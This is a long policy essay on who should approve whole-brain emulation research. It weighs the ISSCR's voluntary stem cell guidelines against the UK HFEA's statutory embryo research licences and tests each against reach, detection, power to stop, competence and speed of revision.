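# Who should approve brain emulation research: scientific-society guidelines or statutory licences

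## Brain emulation, review gates and what an administrator must do

Whole-brain emulation attempts to reproduce the workings of a particular nervous system in software, using data on its structure and activity. The subjects so far are a worm, a fruit fly and a young fish. If the method works on them, it may eventually work on a mouse, and perhaps on a person. At some stage the software could become sentient, meaning that it could have experiences that feel good or bad, but nobody knows at which stage. This possibility has led to the idea that such projects should need approval before they go further, and to the question of who should give it.

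Biology already uses both guidelines and licences. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a scientific society, writes guidelines for stem cell and embryo research, but they have no legal force of their own. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), a UK public body, issues licences for embryo research, which is unlawful without one. Neither system was designed for brain emulation. How well either would suit it depends on what emulation research involves and what a reviewer would have to do.

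### Recording, mapping, running

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field, divide the work into three steps.

Researchers first record neural activity while the animal is alive. They can insert electrodes, which detect the individual electrical pulses (spikes) of a few hundred to a few thousand neurons, or make active neurons fluoresce and film them, which captures far more cells but with less precise timing. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, for minutes or hours at a time.

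Mapping a brain destroys it, because technicians must preserve it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work.

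Complete connectomes exist for the worm, which has 302 neurons, and for the fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the newest fruit fly map, with over 166,000 neurons, as the largest of any brain. The zebrafish is next. In the *Fish Fire&Wire* project, Janelia (a research campus in the United States), Harvard and Google recorded one young zebrafish's brain activity during a set of behaviours and then mapped the same animal's wiring. Modellers badly need both kinds of data from one individual, but such data are very rare.

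Mapping a whole mouse brain is a much harder problem, and mapping a human one is not yet feasible. The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million to image a whole mouse brain and a further $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. The second figure may already be too high, since Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer AI tracing has reduced the cost of checking to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre.

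Running the model is the last step, and it relies on many guesses. In the simplest models, each neuron adds up its incoming signals, leaks some of the total away, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. The connectome supplies the wiring and the number of contacts between any two cells, but not the thresholds. Much later work builds on a 2024 fly-brain model that gives every neuron the same threshold, because no one can measure thresholds cell by cell, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can you run a brain from a map of its connections?").

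*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that wiring alone can produce more behaviour than one might expect. The researchers took the 172,433 neurons of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, left every parameter at its published value, and put the network in a simulated body. Across nine arenas with walls, the simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. As a control, they shuffled each neuron's partners while keeping the number and type of its connections, and the success rate fell to 18%. It fell to 2% when they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off. The simulated fly could also learn to avoid an odour it had approached, when certain synapses were weakened under a dopamine signal, as happens in real flies.

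Of 15 nerve pathways with a known role in behaviour, seven passed outright. The command for an escape jump did not get through, because in a real fly it travels partly over an electrical junction that the map leaves out. An odour activated 68% of the cells in the model's learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. One large neuron that inhibits those cells in a real fly excited them in the model, because software had predicted the wrong chemical messenger for it from the images. Minnick and colleagues also wrote the two fixed rules that connect the network to the body, so part of the walking comes from those rules rather than from the fly.

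Whether to call this an emulation is partly a matter of definition. For Zanichelli and colleagues, a simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The team's threshold for calling a model "whole brain" still varies. They require at least 90% of the neurons, but the web edition, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

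The field has working, partly wrong models of very small nervous systems. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an essay on strategy, still proposes the 302-neuron worm for a "first actual attempt". Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says flatly that no one has uploaded a fly and that the virtual flies are not conscious, although bolder claims are circulating, including the one in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

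### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Mineault is probably right about today's flies, but no test could confirm it, and the same will be true of a better model of a bigger animal. Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford who has written on emulation since the 2000s, told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that there would likely be no agreement on whether software can suffer and "no easy way to prove it".

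The usual evidence of pain is less useful for emulations than for animals. People infer that a mouse is in pain from its behaviour and from how its nervous system resembles their own. A good emulation of the mouse will flinch because its makers copied the circuit that produces flinching. People who think feeling depends on what a brain does, whatever it is made of, and people who think it requires living tissue both expect the flinch, so watching the software cannot settle which of them is right.

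Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a "principle of analogy" for treating emulations whose mental properties are uncertain. As BioEdge quotes it, one should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg allows an exception in remarks carried by MacSurfer, where he says that emulations should be treated like the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence".

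The rule is attractive because it builds on settled practice. Laboratories already have limits on what they may do to a mouse, and the same limits can apply to an emulated mouse without anyone first solving the problem of consciousness. The requirements also scale with those for the living animal. Researchers experiment on fruit flies with few formalities, so the rule requires very little for an emulated fly.

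It still has weak points, one of which is that caution can do harm. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, warn of two errors with AI systems: treating a being that can suffer as an object, and treating an object as a being that can suffer. They think the first error is often so much worse with animals that caution is the obvious policy, but that both errors could do grave harm with AI, so erring on the side of caution is no longer simple. Emulated animals fall somewhere between the two cases, and it is easy to overlook that the second error can harm live animals. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) notes that one reason to build virtual animals is to replace experiments on live ones. Rules that make a virtual mouse as much trouble to use as a real one would give laboratories less reason to switch.

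Partial copies are even harder to match to animals. It is unclear which animal corresponds to a network in which seven of 15 pathways work. A crude copy may not matter less than a faithful one, since Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first machines to have experiences might also be badly impaired, and might experience their impairments. Other questions have no animal counterpart, because software can run in a thousand copies, or stop and resume from a saved state. The ethics of animal experiments was not developed to determine whether deleting one of many copies is a death.

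None of this defeats the principle. I wouldn't call it the best default on offer, but I think it is a serviceable one. However, it doesn't specify who should decide which animal a model corresponds to and when the countervailing evidence is good enough. The people building the model are poorly placed to decide, since they want to run it. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper accepted by *Science and Engineering Ethics*, reaches a similar conclusion from another direction. It argues that worries about how vulnerable emulated minds would be are more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics.

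### What a gate is

A gate is a point at which a project may not continue until a reviewer has approved the next stage. A duty to report that stage afterwards is not a gate. Suppose a laboratory has a wiring map and activity recordings from the brain of one larval zebrafish. It may build a model and test parts of it against the recordings without approval. It must get approval before it first runs the whole-brain model in a simulated body with input to the nerves that respond to injury. The reviewer can approve the run, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as leaving the injury input disconnected or limiting the length of each run.

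The right place for the gate is less obvious than the example suggests. Any suffering can begin only when the model runs, which is a reason to put the gate there. But running the model needs the least equipment and is the least visible stage. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, whereas the Wellcome estimate for imaging a mouse brain involved 20 electron microscopes working for about five years. An earlier gate, on the mapping, would be far easier to enforce, but it would also delay a great deal of harmless anatomical research.

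There appears to be no review gate for emulation research anywhere. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethics out of their survey. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, has an ethics framework that covers researchers' responsibilities, patients' consent and access, and effects on society, but it does not include a power to halt a project. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, says in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that research on governing the technology could be important, and that it knows of nobody working full time on whether to pursue emulation at all. A company or university may have an unpublished internal rule, so the absence of a gate is likely but not proven.

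### The administrator's jobs

Whoever runs a gate is its administrator, and the work has five parts.

The administrator must first sort projects into those that need review, those that do not, and perhaps some that nobody should attempt. Counting neurons is easy but a poor way to do this. A threshold of "at least 90% of the brain", for example, would require review for the emulated fly that hunts for odours but not for a detailed model of a mouse's pain system.

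The administrator must next review the projects it has identified. Ordinary laboratory approvals, for safety or for the use of live animals, may not apply to a project that consists of code and downloaded data, so emulation would need specialised review by a committee with scientific, ethical, legal and lay members.

After approving a project, the administrator must monitor whether researchers keep to the terms. This is hard with software, because a researcher can reconnect the zebrafish model's injury input by editing one line of code. The administrator must also sanction those who break the rules, either by withdrawing approval or by imposing a heavier penalty. And it must revise the rules as the science advances, since a category that made sense for worms may be useless for fish.

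### Five tests

An administrator can have all five jobs on paper and still fail to stop anything. Five plain questions show whether it could.

- Reach: whom does the regime cover? Emulation draws in universities, start-ups and hobbyists with a downloaded connectome. A rule that binds only the first group leaves the others free to do the same work.
- Detection: would it notice a breach? Nothing leaves the building when a model runs, and no animal house has to order more mice.
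- Power to stop: can it stop a project? Law is one way. Another is a control point, a resource the project cannot do without, such as tissue, data, money or computing time, whose holder can refuse it.
- Competence: does it understand the work? Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Reviewers who know the subject will often be colleagues or competitors of the applicant, and some will have money at stake: Philip Shiu, one of the survey's five authors and the first author of the 2024 fly-brain model, holds equity in an emulation start-up.
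- Speed of revision: how fast can it change its rules? *The cyborg fly* (2026), a preprint from November, lists several other works from the same year on simulating a fly from its wiring. A committee that meets to amend its categories every five years would have missed all of them.

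## The stem cell society's guidelines: three categories and how they are enforced

In 2016 ISSCR had 4,100 researchers from more than 60 countries, according to Progress Educational Trust, a UK charity that reports on fertility and genetics. The society's influence comes from its *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025), which sort experiments by how much review they need. The latest version, published in August 2025, changed only the 2021 version's sections on embryo models, three-dimensional structures grown from stem cells to imitate stages of an embryo's development.

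### The categories

ISSCR's chapter on laboratory work, *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), sorts research into three categories and divides the first and third into two subcategories each.

| Category | What the researcher must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Get the ordinary laboratory approvals | Growing existing stem cell lines in a dish; turning ordinary body cells into stem cells |
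| 1B | Report the work to the specialised committee | Putting human stem cells into animal embryos in a dish, with no pregnancy; making human eggs or sperm from stem cells without trying to fertilise them |
| 2 | Wait for the specialised committee's approval | Experiments on embryos left over from fertility treatment; editing an embryo's genes in the laboratory; growing embryo models |
| 3A | Leave it alone for now | Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo; using eggs or sperm made from stem cells to have a child |
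| 3B | Leave it alone | Putting an embryo model in a womb; cloning a baby; putting a human embryo in an animal's womb |

Category 1A research is exempt from specialised review, and most of it is routine work that ordinary laboratory committees already look at. The category includes neural organoids, which are small cultures of brain cells, because ISSCR sees no biological evidence that they feel pain. Researchers may also transplant human stem cells into the brains of living animals without specialised review, but the committee that oversees animal experiments must bring in someone who knows stem cell or developmental biology. The researchers need data on normal animals for comparison. They should start with small pilot studies, watch for changes in the animals' welfare, and report to a committee that can alter the experiment midway or withdraw the animals. These are the closest the guidelines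 come to controls on suffering, and they would suit an emulated mouse better than anything ISSCR has written about embryos.

Category 1B research must be reported but doesn't need approval. ISSCR wants the reports so that committees can spot work that may need full review later. For emulation, a similar reporting duty would be an easy way to keep track of fly models, which few people would want to put through committee review.

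ISSCR puts an experiment in category 3A because it is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical questions, but accepts that there may be good reasons to do it one day. For example, eggs or sperm made from stem cells might let people made infertile by childhood cancer treatment have children. Category 3B is for experiments that, by broad international consensus, lack a compelling scientific rationale or that many people consider unethical. Better safety data could move an experiment out of 3A, but moving one out of 3B would require the consensus to change.

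### A proposal in Category 2

Suppose researchers at a university want to find out why many early pregnancies fail. They plan to grow blastoids, embryo models that imitate the hollow ball of cells an embryo forms five or six days after fertilisation, and let them attach to a culture of cells from the lining of the womb. *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* (Lewis and Holm, 2026) describes two recent systems of this kind.

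The researchers first ask the committee which category applies. The womb-lining culture alone does not need specialised review. Adding a blastoid moves the protocol into Category 2, and the researchers may not begin until the committee approves it.

The review can take place at the university or at regional or national level, but ISSCR does not run the committee. An existing ethics committee can do the review if it has the expertise. Its members must include scientists or doctors who know the subject, some of whom have no part in the project, as well as ethicists, people who know the local law, and community members whom the university does not employ. All members must disclose financial and other conflicts of interest.

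The team must persuade reviewers that the science is sound and that it can do the work. For embryo models, this includes showing earlier experience with animal embryos and stem cells. The team must also explain why it needs human cells rather than animals, and why a simpler model would not answer the question. If it wanted to compare its blastoids with donated embryos, it would also have to justify the number of embryos. ISSCR has since published separate guidance for review boards on what counts as an adequate scientific justification.

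The researchers must also propose a time limit for the cultures, based on the stage of development they want to observe. Open-ended culture is never acceptable. The researchers can ask for more time later, but the committee can consider the request only if they have kept it up to date on the experiments so far.

Emulation reviewers could use this approach almost unchanged. For the zebrafish model with the injury input, a committee might approve ten minutes of simulated time, read the report, and then decide whether to approve an hour.

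ISSCR recommends that the blastoid team state, in its paper and any preprint, which law applies to embryo models where it did the work and which ISSCR category the work falls under.

Published papers describe reviews much like this one. *Reconstructing aspects of human embryogenesis with pluripotent stem cells* reports that a committee at the California Institute of Technology approved the work under ISSCR's 2016 guidelines, and that every experiment ended by day 8. The paper also reports philanthropic funding, which suggests that this kind of review does not depend on a government grant. *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos* describes a more extensive review at Oregon Health & Science University, which convened extra panels to judge the study's scientific merit and ethics and kept the panel members' names from the research team.

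### When no single protocol leads to an embryo

Lewis and Holm point out that committees normally review one protocol at a time. A research programme could develop placental tissue, a womb-lining culture and a partial stem cell structure under three separate exempt protocols, then combine them into an embryo model, and the committee might hear of it late. Lewis and Holm suggest that researchers notify the committee when they plan a step that would make a structure substantially more like an embryo. A short note would do, and the committee could decide whether to hold a full review.

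The line between Categories 1A and 2 is also hard to draw. The guidelines clearly exempt a culture of placental cells but not a blastoid. Laboratories also grow structures that imitate only one part or stage of an embryo, such as the early head-to-tail axis. ISSCR's working group treated these as Category 2, but the guidelines leave out its list of examples, so two committees could reach different decisions about the same structure.

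Both problems would be worse for emulation. One laboratory records the neurons, another maps them, a third writes the model, and a fourth supplies the simulated body, often using data that anyone can download. Each could truthfully tell a committee that its own protocol doesn't lead to an animal that can suffer.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The system began in the United States, where scientists had no licensing authority to apply to. In 1998, researchers derived the first human embryonic stem cell line by a method that destroys the embryo, and this started a long public argument. *Ethical issues in stem cell research and therapy* reports that the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee in 2003 to write guidelines for the field. They came out in 2005. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *How embryonic stem cell research set precedent for self-regulation* (2015),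 American researchers imposed these rules on themselves in response to the public debate and the absence of federal regulation. The rules were meant to ensure that couples had freely donated embryos they would otherwise have discarded, and they limited experiments that mixed human and animal embryonic material. ISSCR based its own guidelines on them.

American universities also set up new embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committees. They already had boards to protect human research subjects, but *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* explains that stem cell work raised questions beyond those boards' mission and expertise. These included whether a project justified the use of eggs and embryos, and whether human cells in an animal's brain might give the animal human characteristics.

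No federal law required universities to have an ESCRO. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (2021) notes that the United States had no central authority over embryo research and no federal requirement for institutional oversight, except where the research was meant to lead to a treatment. China and India had no national authority either.

Funders imposed some of the oversight that the law did not. California's stem cell agency, which pays for research in the state, gives grants only to institutions with an oversight committee that reviews, approves and oversees the funded projects. This condition applies only to work the agency funds, so ISSCR asks all funders to pledge to follow its guidelines or equivalent ones, and to require the same of everyone they fund.

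Journals can apply pressure by refusing to publish an experiment, but only after it is finished. Under the guidelines, editors and peer reviewers may ask to see the research protocol and proof of where the cells came from. ISSCR holds the senior author responsible for compliance, including that of junior colleagues.

Control over tissue is probably the strongest means of enforcement, because whoever holds the tissue can refuse to supply it before the work starts. The Caltech team obtained its embryos from a repository at the University of Southern California after the repository's ethics committee agreed unanimously. The stem cell bank at the University of California, Los Angeles, supplied two embryonic lines for *TFAP2A+ embryonic progenitor cells undergo fate diversification* after an oversight committee approved the research. If refused, either team would have had to look elsewhere. Other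 repositories should ask similar questions, since ISSCR wants depositors to attest that they had consent and proper oversight.

States have also turned the same ideas into their own rules. ISSCR encourages this. Its *Fundamental Ethical Principles* (2025) describes the guidelines as subordinate to local law, but able to inform new laws and cover practices that legislation misses. *Stem Cell Statute in Jordan* lists specialised committees in the United States, Canada and India, and reports that many jurisdictions have adapted the arrangement of having such a committee work alongside the ordinary ethics committee. Japan has separate guidelines and laws for much of the same research, according to *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines*. A Yale team reports in *Self-patterning of human stem cells into post-implantation lineages* that it followed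 Connecticut's state policies as well as ISSCR's guidelines. Where a state has written a requirement into its own law, the requirement is binding even though ISSCR's guidelines have no legal force.

The guidelines have one clear advantage over any national licence: they apply across borders. *Human embryo polarization requires PLC signaling to mediate trophectoderm specification* came from researchers at five sites in Spain, the United Kingdom, China and the United States, and declares that all the work complied with ISSCR's guidelines, whereas no single country's authority could have covered all five sites.

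### Evidence on compliance

There is little evidence on whether researchers follow the guidelines. In *Transparency in controversial research*, Venkatesh, Iltis and Matthews (2024) reviewed the requirements of leading biomedical journals after ISSCR's 2021 revision and found only one publisher that required an ethics statement for work with human embryos. Every paper they then examined from such journals had an ethics statement of some kind, although the content and position varied.

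This is encouraging, since most of these authors probably included statements that no journal required. But it is weak evidence of compliance, because authors write their own ethics statements and a survey of published papers will miss anyone who broke the rules and said nothing.

Some researchers stop earlier than the guidelines require. *Human blastoids model blastocyst development and implantation* reports that the researchers did not take their embryo models past the stage an embryo normally reaches after 14 days, and adds that the ISSCR would not have forbidden going further.

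A less flattering example is *Stem Cell Reports*, the society's own journal, which since October 2023 has required authors to complete a checklist based on ISSCR's technical standards for describing and testing human stem cells. The standards are separate from the ethical guidelines, but the journal enforces them in much the same way, by asking authors to declare what they did. In *Enhancing rigor and reproducibility*, Rossant (2026), the journal's editor-in-chief, cites a survey of a small sample of the checklists. Many were incomplete, and the missing information was not in the papers either. Until then, editors had only scanned the checklists. Peer reviewers have received them since April 2026.

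ISSCR's own journal took two and a half years to start checking a compulsory form properly, so other journals are unlikely to check a voluntary statement very carefully. They could ask for something easier to verify. *Promoting the adoption of best practices and standards* reports that another journal, *Stem Cell Research*, requires authors who describe a new stem cell line to register it and obtain a unique identifier, which any reader can look up. An emulation journal could ask for a registration number for each approved run.

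Nobody appears to have surveyed universities with embryo research to find out how many have a committee that meets ISSCR's description, how often these committees refuse a project, or whether anyone checks that cultures ended on the agreed day.

### Scientists judging scientists

The obvious objection is that scientists are judging themselves. The scientists who wrote the guidelines have openly preferred this. One of them, the bioengineer Charles Murry, said in 2016 that "self-regulation is the best form of regulation," The Scientist reported. According to Progress Educational Trust, they also hoped to avoid calls for strict legal regulation that could impede research. It's reasonable to worry that people who write rules to keep legislators away will write lenient ones.

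The usual reply is that the committees include outsiders, and it has some merit. Josephine Johnston, a bioethicist, sat on the ESCRO shared by three New York research institutions from 2006 to 2020 (The Hastings Center, *Josephine Johnston CV 2023*, 2023). A year after she left, Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021) publicly criticised the society's new guidelines in *ISSCR: grave omission of age limit for embryo research*. She was still willing to disagree with stem cell scientists after fourteen years of reviewing stem cell projects.

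But her criticism concerned a rule, and the reply about outsiders is much weaker for rules, because an outsider on a university committee can vote against a project but has no vote on what ISSCR removes from its list of forbidden experiments. ISSCR's 2016 guidelines prohibited experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, citing a broad international consensus. The 2021 version dropped the prohibition, and Johnston and colleagues objected that it proposed no other limit.

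The society's current guidelines call for public discussion of longer culture, and would let a committee consider it only where there is broad public support and local rules allow it. But nobody has the job of deciding when support is broad enough. In a country without a law on the subject, the decision could easily fall to the committee at the university that wants to do the work.

Lewis and Holm accept that leading scientists have to help write the rules, because the distinctions are technical, and they allege no impropriety. But they want ISSCR to publish its reasons for contested limits and explain how it handled conflicts of interest. They find little in its stated ethical principles, for instance, that explains why embryo models need a time limit at all. Their request seems right, and meeting it would take the society little effort. Such disclosure would matter more in a field as small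 as emulation, where the same few people could write the rules, review projects and submit their own.

### How the guidelines do on the five tests

BioEdge reported that a group of bioethicists writing in *Nature* in 2016 called ISSCR's guidelines a model for other contentious fields. As a model for approving emulation research, they are good in some respects and poor in others.

ISSCR describes the guidelines as a code of conduct for all researchers in the field, and its ban on putting embryo models in a womb explicitly covers commercial work. In practice, though, they constrain only people who need a university post, a grant, donated tissue or a publication. A company with private money and no wish to publish may need none of these if it can make its own cells. Under ISSCR's principles, scientists should answer amateur biologists' reasonable requests for information, but this does little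 to restrain the amateurs.

Unapproved work is hard to detect under the ISSCR guidelines. ISSCR makes the committees responsible for monitoring but provides no inspectors, and a committee probably learns most of what it knows from the researchers' own reports. Unapproved work may come to light only when someone tries to publish it. Embryo research at least leaves consent forms and repository records to compare with the reports, while an emulation run might not leave any comparable records.

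A university that takes its committee seriously can stop a project, because it employs the researchers and owns the building. Funders and tissue banks add to this power. Outside universities, the power to stop a project is weak. A tissue bank can refuse to supply an embryo, but nobody can take back a connectome that is already public, so emulation research would lose this check, and the loss would be serious.

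The regime's greatest strength is the competence of its committees. They are close to the research and can add a geneticist or a physiologist when a project needs one. An emulation committee could likewise add a neuroscientist and a specialist in animal pain without anyone having to amend a statute. The worry is that committees may not be independent of the researchers they review. The best remedy is probably Oregon's, where the researchers did not know who was on the extra panels.

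ISSCR revises its guidelines fairly quickly. It published the first set in 2006 and new versions in 2016, 2021 and 2025, so the gaps have shortened from ten years to five and then four. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* attributes the 2021 revision to rapid progress in the laboratory. In 2025 the society revised its guidance on one subject and left the rest as it was. Four years would still be too slow for emulation, but a society could move faster by keeping its examples for each category in a separate list and updating that list every few months.

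## The UK embryo research licence: how a statutory authority says yes or no

An ethics committee that turns down a project under ISSCR's guidelines depends on the university to enforce the refusal. In the United Kingdom, anyone who experiments on a live human embryo without a licence commits a crime, whether or not they have a university post, a grant or plans to publish. The rule comes from the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which also created the HFEA to issue the licences. Parliament has made one major revision to the Act, in 2008.

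### What the Act forbids and what it licenses

The Act covers embryos outside the body. Under its sections on *Activities governed by the Act*, nobody may create, keep or use one for research without a licence. The HFEA cannot license anyone to put a human embryo in an animal, or to keep an embryo once the primitive streak appears. The streak is the first visible sign of the head-to-tail axis. The Act treats it as appearing within 14 days of the start of the embryo's creation, not counting time in storage, so the limit is 14 days or the appearance of the streak, whichever comes first.

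The rules on pregnancy are stricter still, and allow only a "permitted embryo" to be placed in a woman. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* defines this as an embryo made from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, with no alteration to its DNA. The definition rules out cloned embryos, edited embryos, and embryos made from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm. ISSCR also tells researchers not to use these embryos to start a pregnancy, but it can change that advice in its next revision.

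| Conduct | Can the HFEA license it? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a cloned or edited embryo in a woman | No | 10 years |
| Keeping an embryo past the streak or 14 days | No | 10 years |
| Putting a human embryo in an animal | No | 10 years |
| Creating an embryo that mixes human and animal material, without a licence | Yes | 10 years |
| Creating, keeping or using an ordinary human embryo for research, without a licence | Yes | 2 years |
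| Knowingly or recklessly giving false information to get a licence | Not applicable | 2 years |

A court can add a fine to any of these prison terms or impose a fine instead. The government's guide for applicants, *Human fertilisation and embryology licence*, mentions up to ten years in prison for failing to obtain a licence, but the Act's maximum is two years for ordinary research that the HFEA could have approved. The scale is not entirely logical, since an unlicensed researcher risks five times as long in prison for a partly animal embryo as for a wholly human one. Parliament added the rules on mixed embryos in 2008.

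Giving false information to the HFEA is an offence that can send a researcher to prison, whereas lying on a journal's ethics form risks a retraction and perhaps the loss of a job. An emulation statute would need a similar offence, because a laboratory could easily mislead a reviewer about what its code does.

A licence must also serve a purpose on a statutory list. The 1990 Act listed five: treating infertility, understanding congenital disease, understanding miscarriage, improving contraception, and detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation. Regulations in 2001 added research into stem cell therapies and serious disease, according to the explanatory notes to the 2008 Act. The 2008 Act then merged the purposes into a single list, which now has eight, including "increasing knowledge about the development of embryos". Ministers can add others by regulation. The HFEA must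 judge the proposed activity "necessary or desirable" for one of these purposes.

Almost any competent embryologist can claim to be increasing knowledge about the development of embryos, so the list probably excludes little beyond frivolous or purely commercial uses. An equivalent list for emulation would have the same weakness if it included "increasing knowledge about the brain", which would be hard to leave out. Applicants face harder questions later, when reviewers ask whether the project needs human embryos at all.

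### From application to decision

According to the HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*, the procedure starts with an enquiry form and a conversation with HFEA staff. Researchers need approval from an independent research ethics committee before applying, so the licence does not replace ethical review. They must also have consent from the people who donated the embryos, eggs or sperm.

The project then needs a "person responsible", who answers for the centre's compliance with the law. This person oversees the work, makes sure staff are properly trained, and sends paperwork and data to the HFEA. Candidates must complete a self-assessment on the legislation before taking the post. The role is useful in any field where several laboratories share a project, because it prevents each of them from saying that someone else was in charge. But it can also give one person more duties than they have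 the power to carry out. The HFEA makes this complaint about the role in clinics in its proposals for reform, *Modernising fertility law* (2023).

The applicant submits the forms online and pays between £500 and £750. Outside experts then check whether the project falls within the Act, whether it needs human embryos to meet its aims, and whether it needs the number and types of embryos requested. If their reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, meet the team and go through the protocols. A Licence Committee then decides the outcome using the inspectors' report, the peer reviews and the application. It considers applications every other month and can grant a licence for up to three years. The HFEA aims to process most applications within four months of receiving all the information it needs.

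The three-year term and the four-month target are current, as far as the HFEA's published guidance shows. The fee may change, because the HFEA began a detailed review of its fees in early 2026 and expects to finish in early 2027, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026). The same report allows a rough check on speed. Across licences of all kinds, the average time from inspection to decision was 60 working days in 2025–26, compared with 54 the year before and a target of 80. For research applications, this figure excludes the peer review, which happens before the inspection.

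Peer reviewers for the HFEA ask much the same questions as an ISSCR committee. But the HFEA also visits the laboratory before work begins, and its committee is not part of the applicant's employer.

If the zebrafish laboratory with the injury input had to apply for such a licence, reviewers could ask whether the research question needs a whole-brain model, whether it needs the injury input, and how many runs it needs. An inspector could watch someone run the model with the input disconnected, but would learn little about what happened after the visit. A three-year term is also long for a field where a laboratory can rebuild its model in a month, so a licence for a fixed number of runs would make more sense.

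### Kathy Niakan's licence

The best-known research licence went to Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London. She wanted to know which genes a human embryo needs in its first week, and planned to start by disabling one called *OCT4* with the editing tool CRISPR to see what went wrong. Her laboratory already held an HFEA research licence, and by September 2015 she had applied to renew it and to include genome editing.

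The Licence Committee considered the application in January 2016, and the HFEA announced its approval on 1 February. The committee added a condition that no editing could begin until a research ethics committee had approved that part of the work. Under the Act, Niakan could not let any embryo develop past 14 days, and nobody could place an edited one in a woman. She planned to stop after about seven days and to use embryos that IVF patients had donated because they no longer needed them for treatment.

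Her team published the results in *Nature* in September 2017. The researchers had first refined the method on mouse embryos and human stem cells, then edited about 40 human embryos. Without a working *OCT4* gene, most could not form a proper blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that blastoids imitate.

The HFEA granted the licence in roughly its stated processing time, even though this was among the first approvals by any national regulator for editing human embryos. No minister had to pass a new rule, because the amended Act regulates the use of an embryo for research, whatever the technique. It therefore automatically covered a method that hardly existed when Parliament last revised the law. A law on emulation should likewise regulate the thing that might suffer and not the method of building it, since a statute about electron microscopes would not cover a model built from some future kind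 of brain scan.

This was an easy case, though, because the applicant was well known to the regulator, worked at a famous institute and had no reason to hide anything. The HFEA's decision shows that a licensing authority can approve a new technique without years of delay, but not how it would deal with an applicant it distrusted or a researcher who didn't apply.

### Staff, money and inspections

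The HFEA is small. According to its annual report, it had 88 staff and a board of 14 at the end of March 2026, and oversaw 136 active clinics and research establishments. During the year it carried out 92 inspections, processed three applications for new licences of any kind and renewed or considered renewing 50. Research is a minor part of its work. The HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) counts 19 establishments licensed for research and 107 clinics licensed for treatment. Since each research licence covers one named project, the number of licences in force may be higher than 19.

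The Act bars doctors and people who work with embryos from chairing the authority. Together with people who fund or commission embryo research, they must also make up less than half of the other members. This addresses the main worry about ISSCR, that scientists write the rules for scientists. The HFEA gets its technical knowledge from specialist inspectors, advisory committees and peer reviewers. A lay majority would be easy to arrange for emulation research too, but it would not fix the shortage of independent reviewers.

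The HFEA's operating income in 2025–26 was £6.8 million, nearly all from licence and treatment fees. The health department gave a further £1.1 million in grants, most of it for new computer systems. If each of the 19 research establishments had paid the top application fee that year, the total would have been £14,250. IVF clinics, and ultimately their patients, therefore pay most of the running costs of the body that also regulates research. A drop in IVF cycles helped push the HFEA into deficit that year.

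An emulation authority would have no patients to help fund it. There would be a few dozen laboratories at most, and fees high enough to support even ten inspectors would drive out the smaller ones, so a government would have to pay. Adding emulation to an existing regulator's work might be cheaper than building a new regulator, but inspectors who know how to check incubators would need to learn to read code.

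By law the HFEA must inspect licensed premises at least every two years. In 2024/25 its inspectors found 131 breaches of the rules, or "non-compliances", in 88 inspections, and graded six of the breaches critical. The published total excludes centres that only do research, so it doesn't show how often embryo researchers break the terms of their licences.

Clinics also report their own accidents and near misses, 1,064 of them in 2025–26, and staff can report wrongdoing to the HFEA confidentially. The authority investigated 13 such allegations from clinics that year, although some fell outside its duties. Such reporting may be the most useful part of the system for software, because a colleague who saw the injury input reconnected would know far more than an inspector who came two years later.

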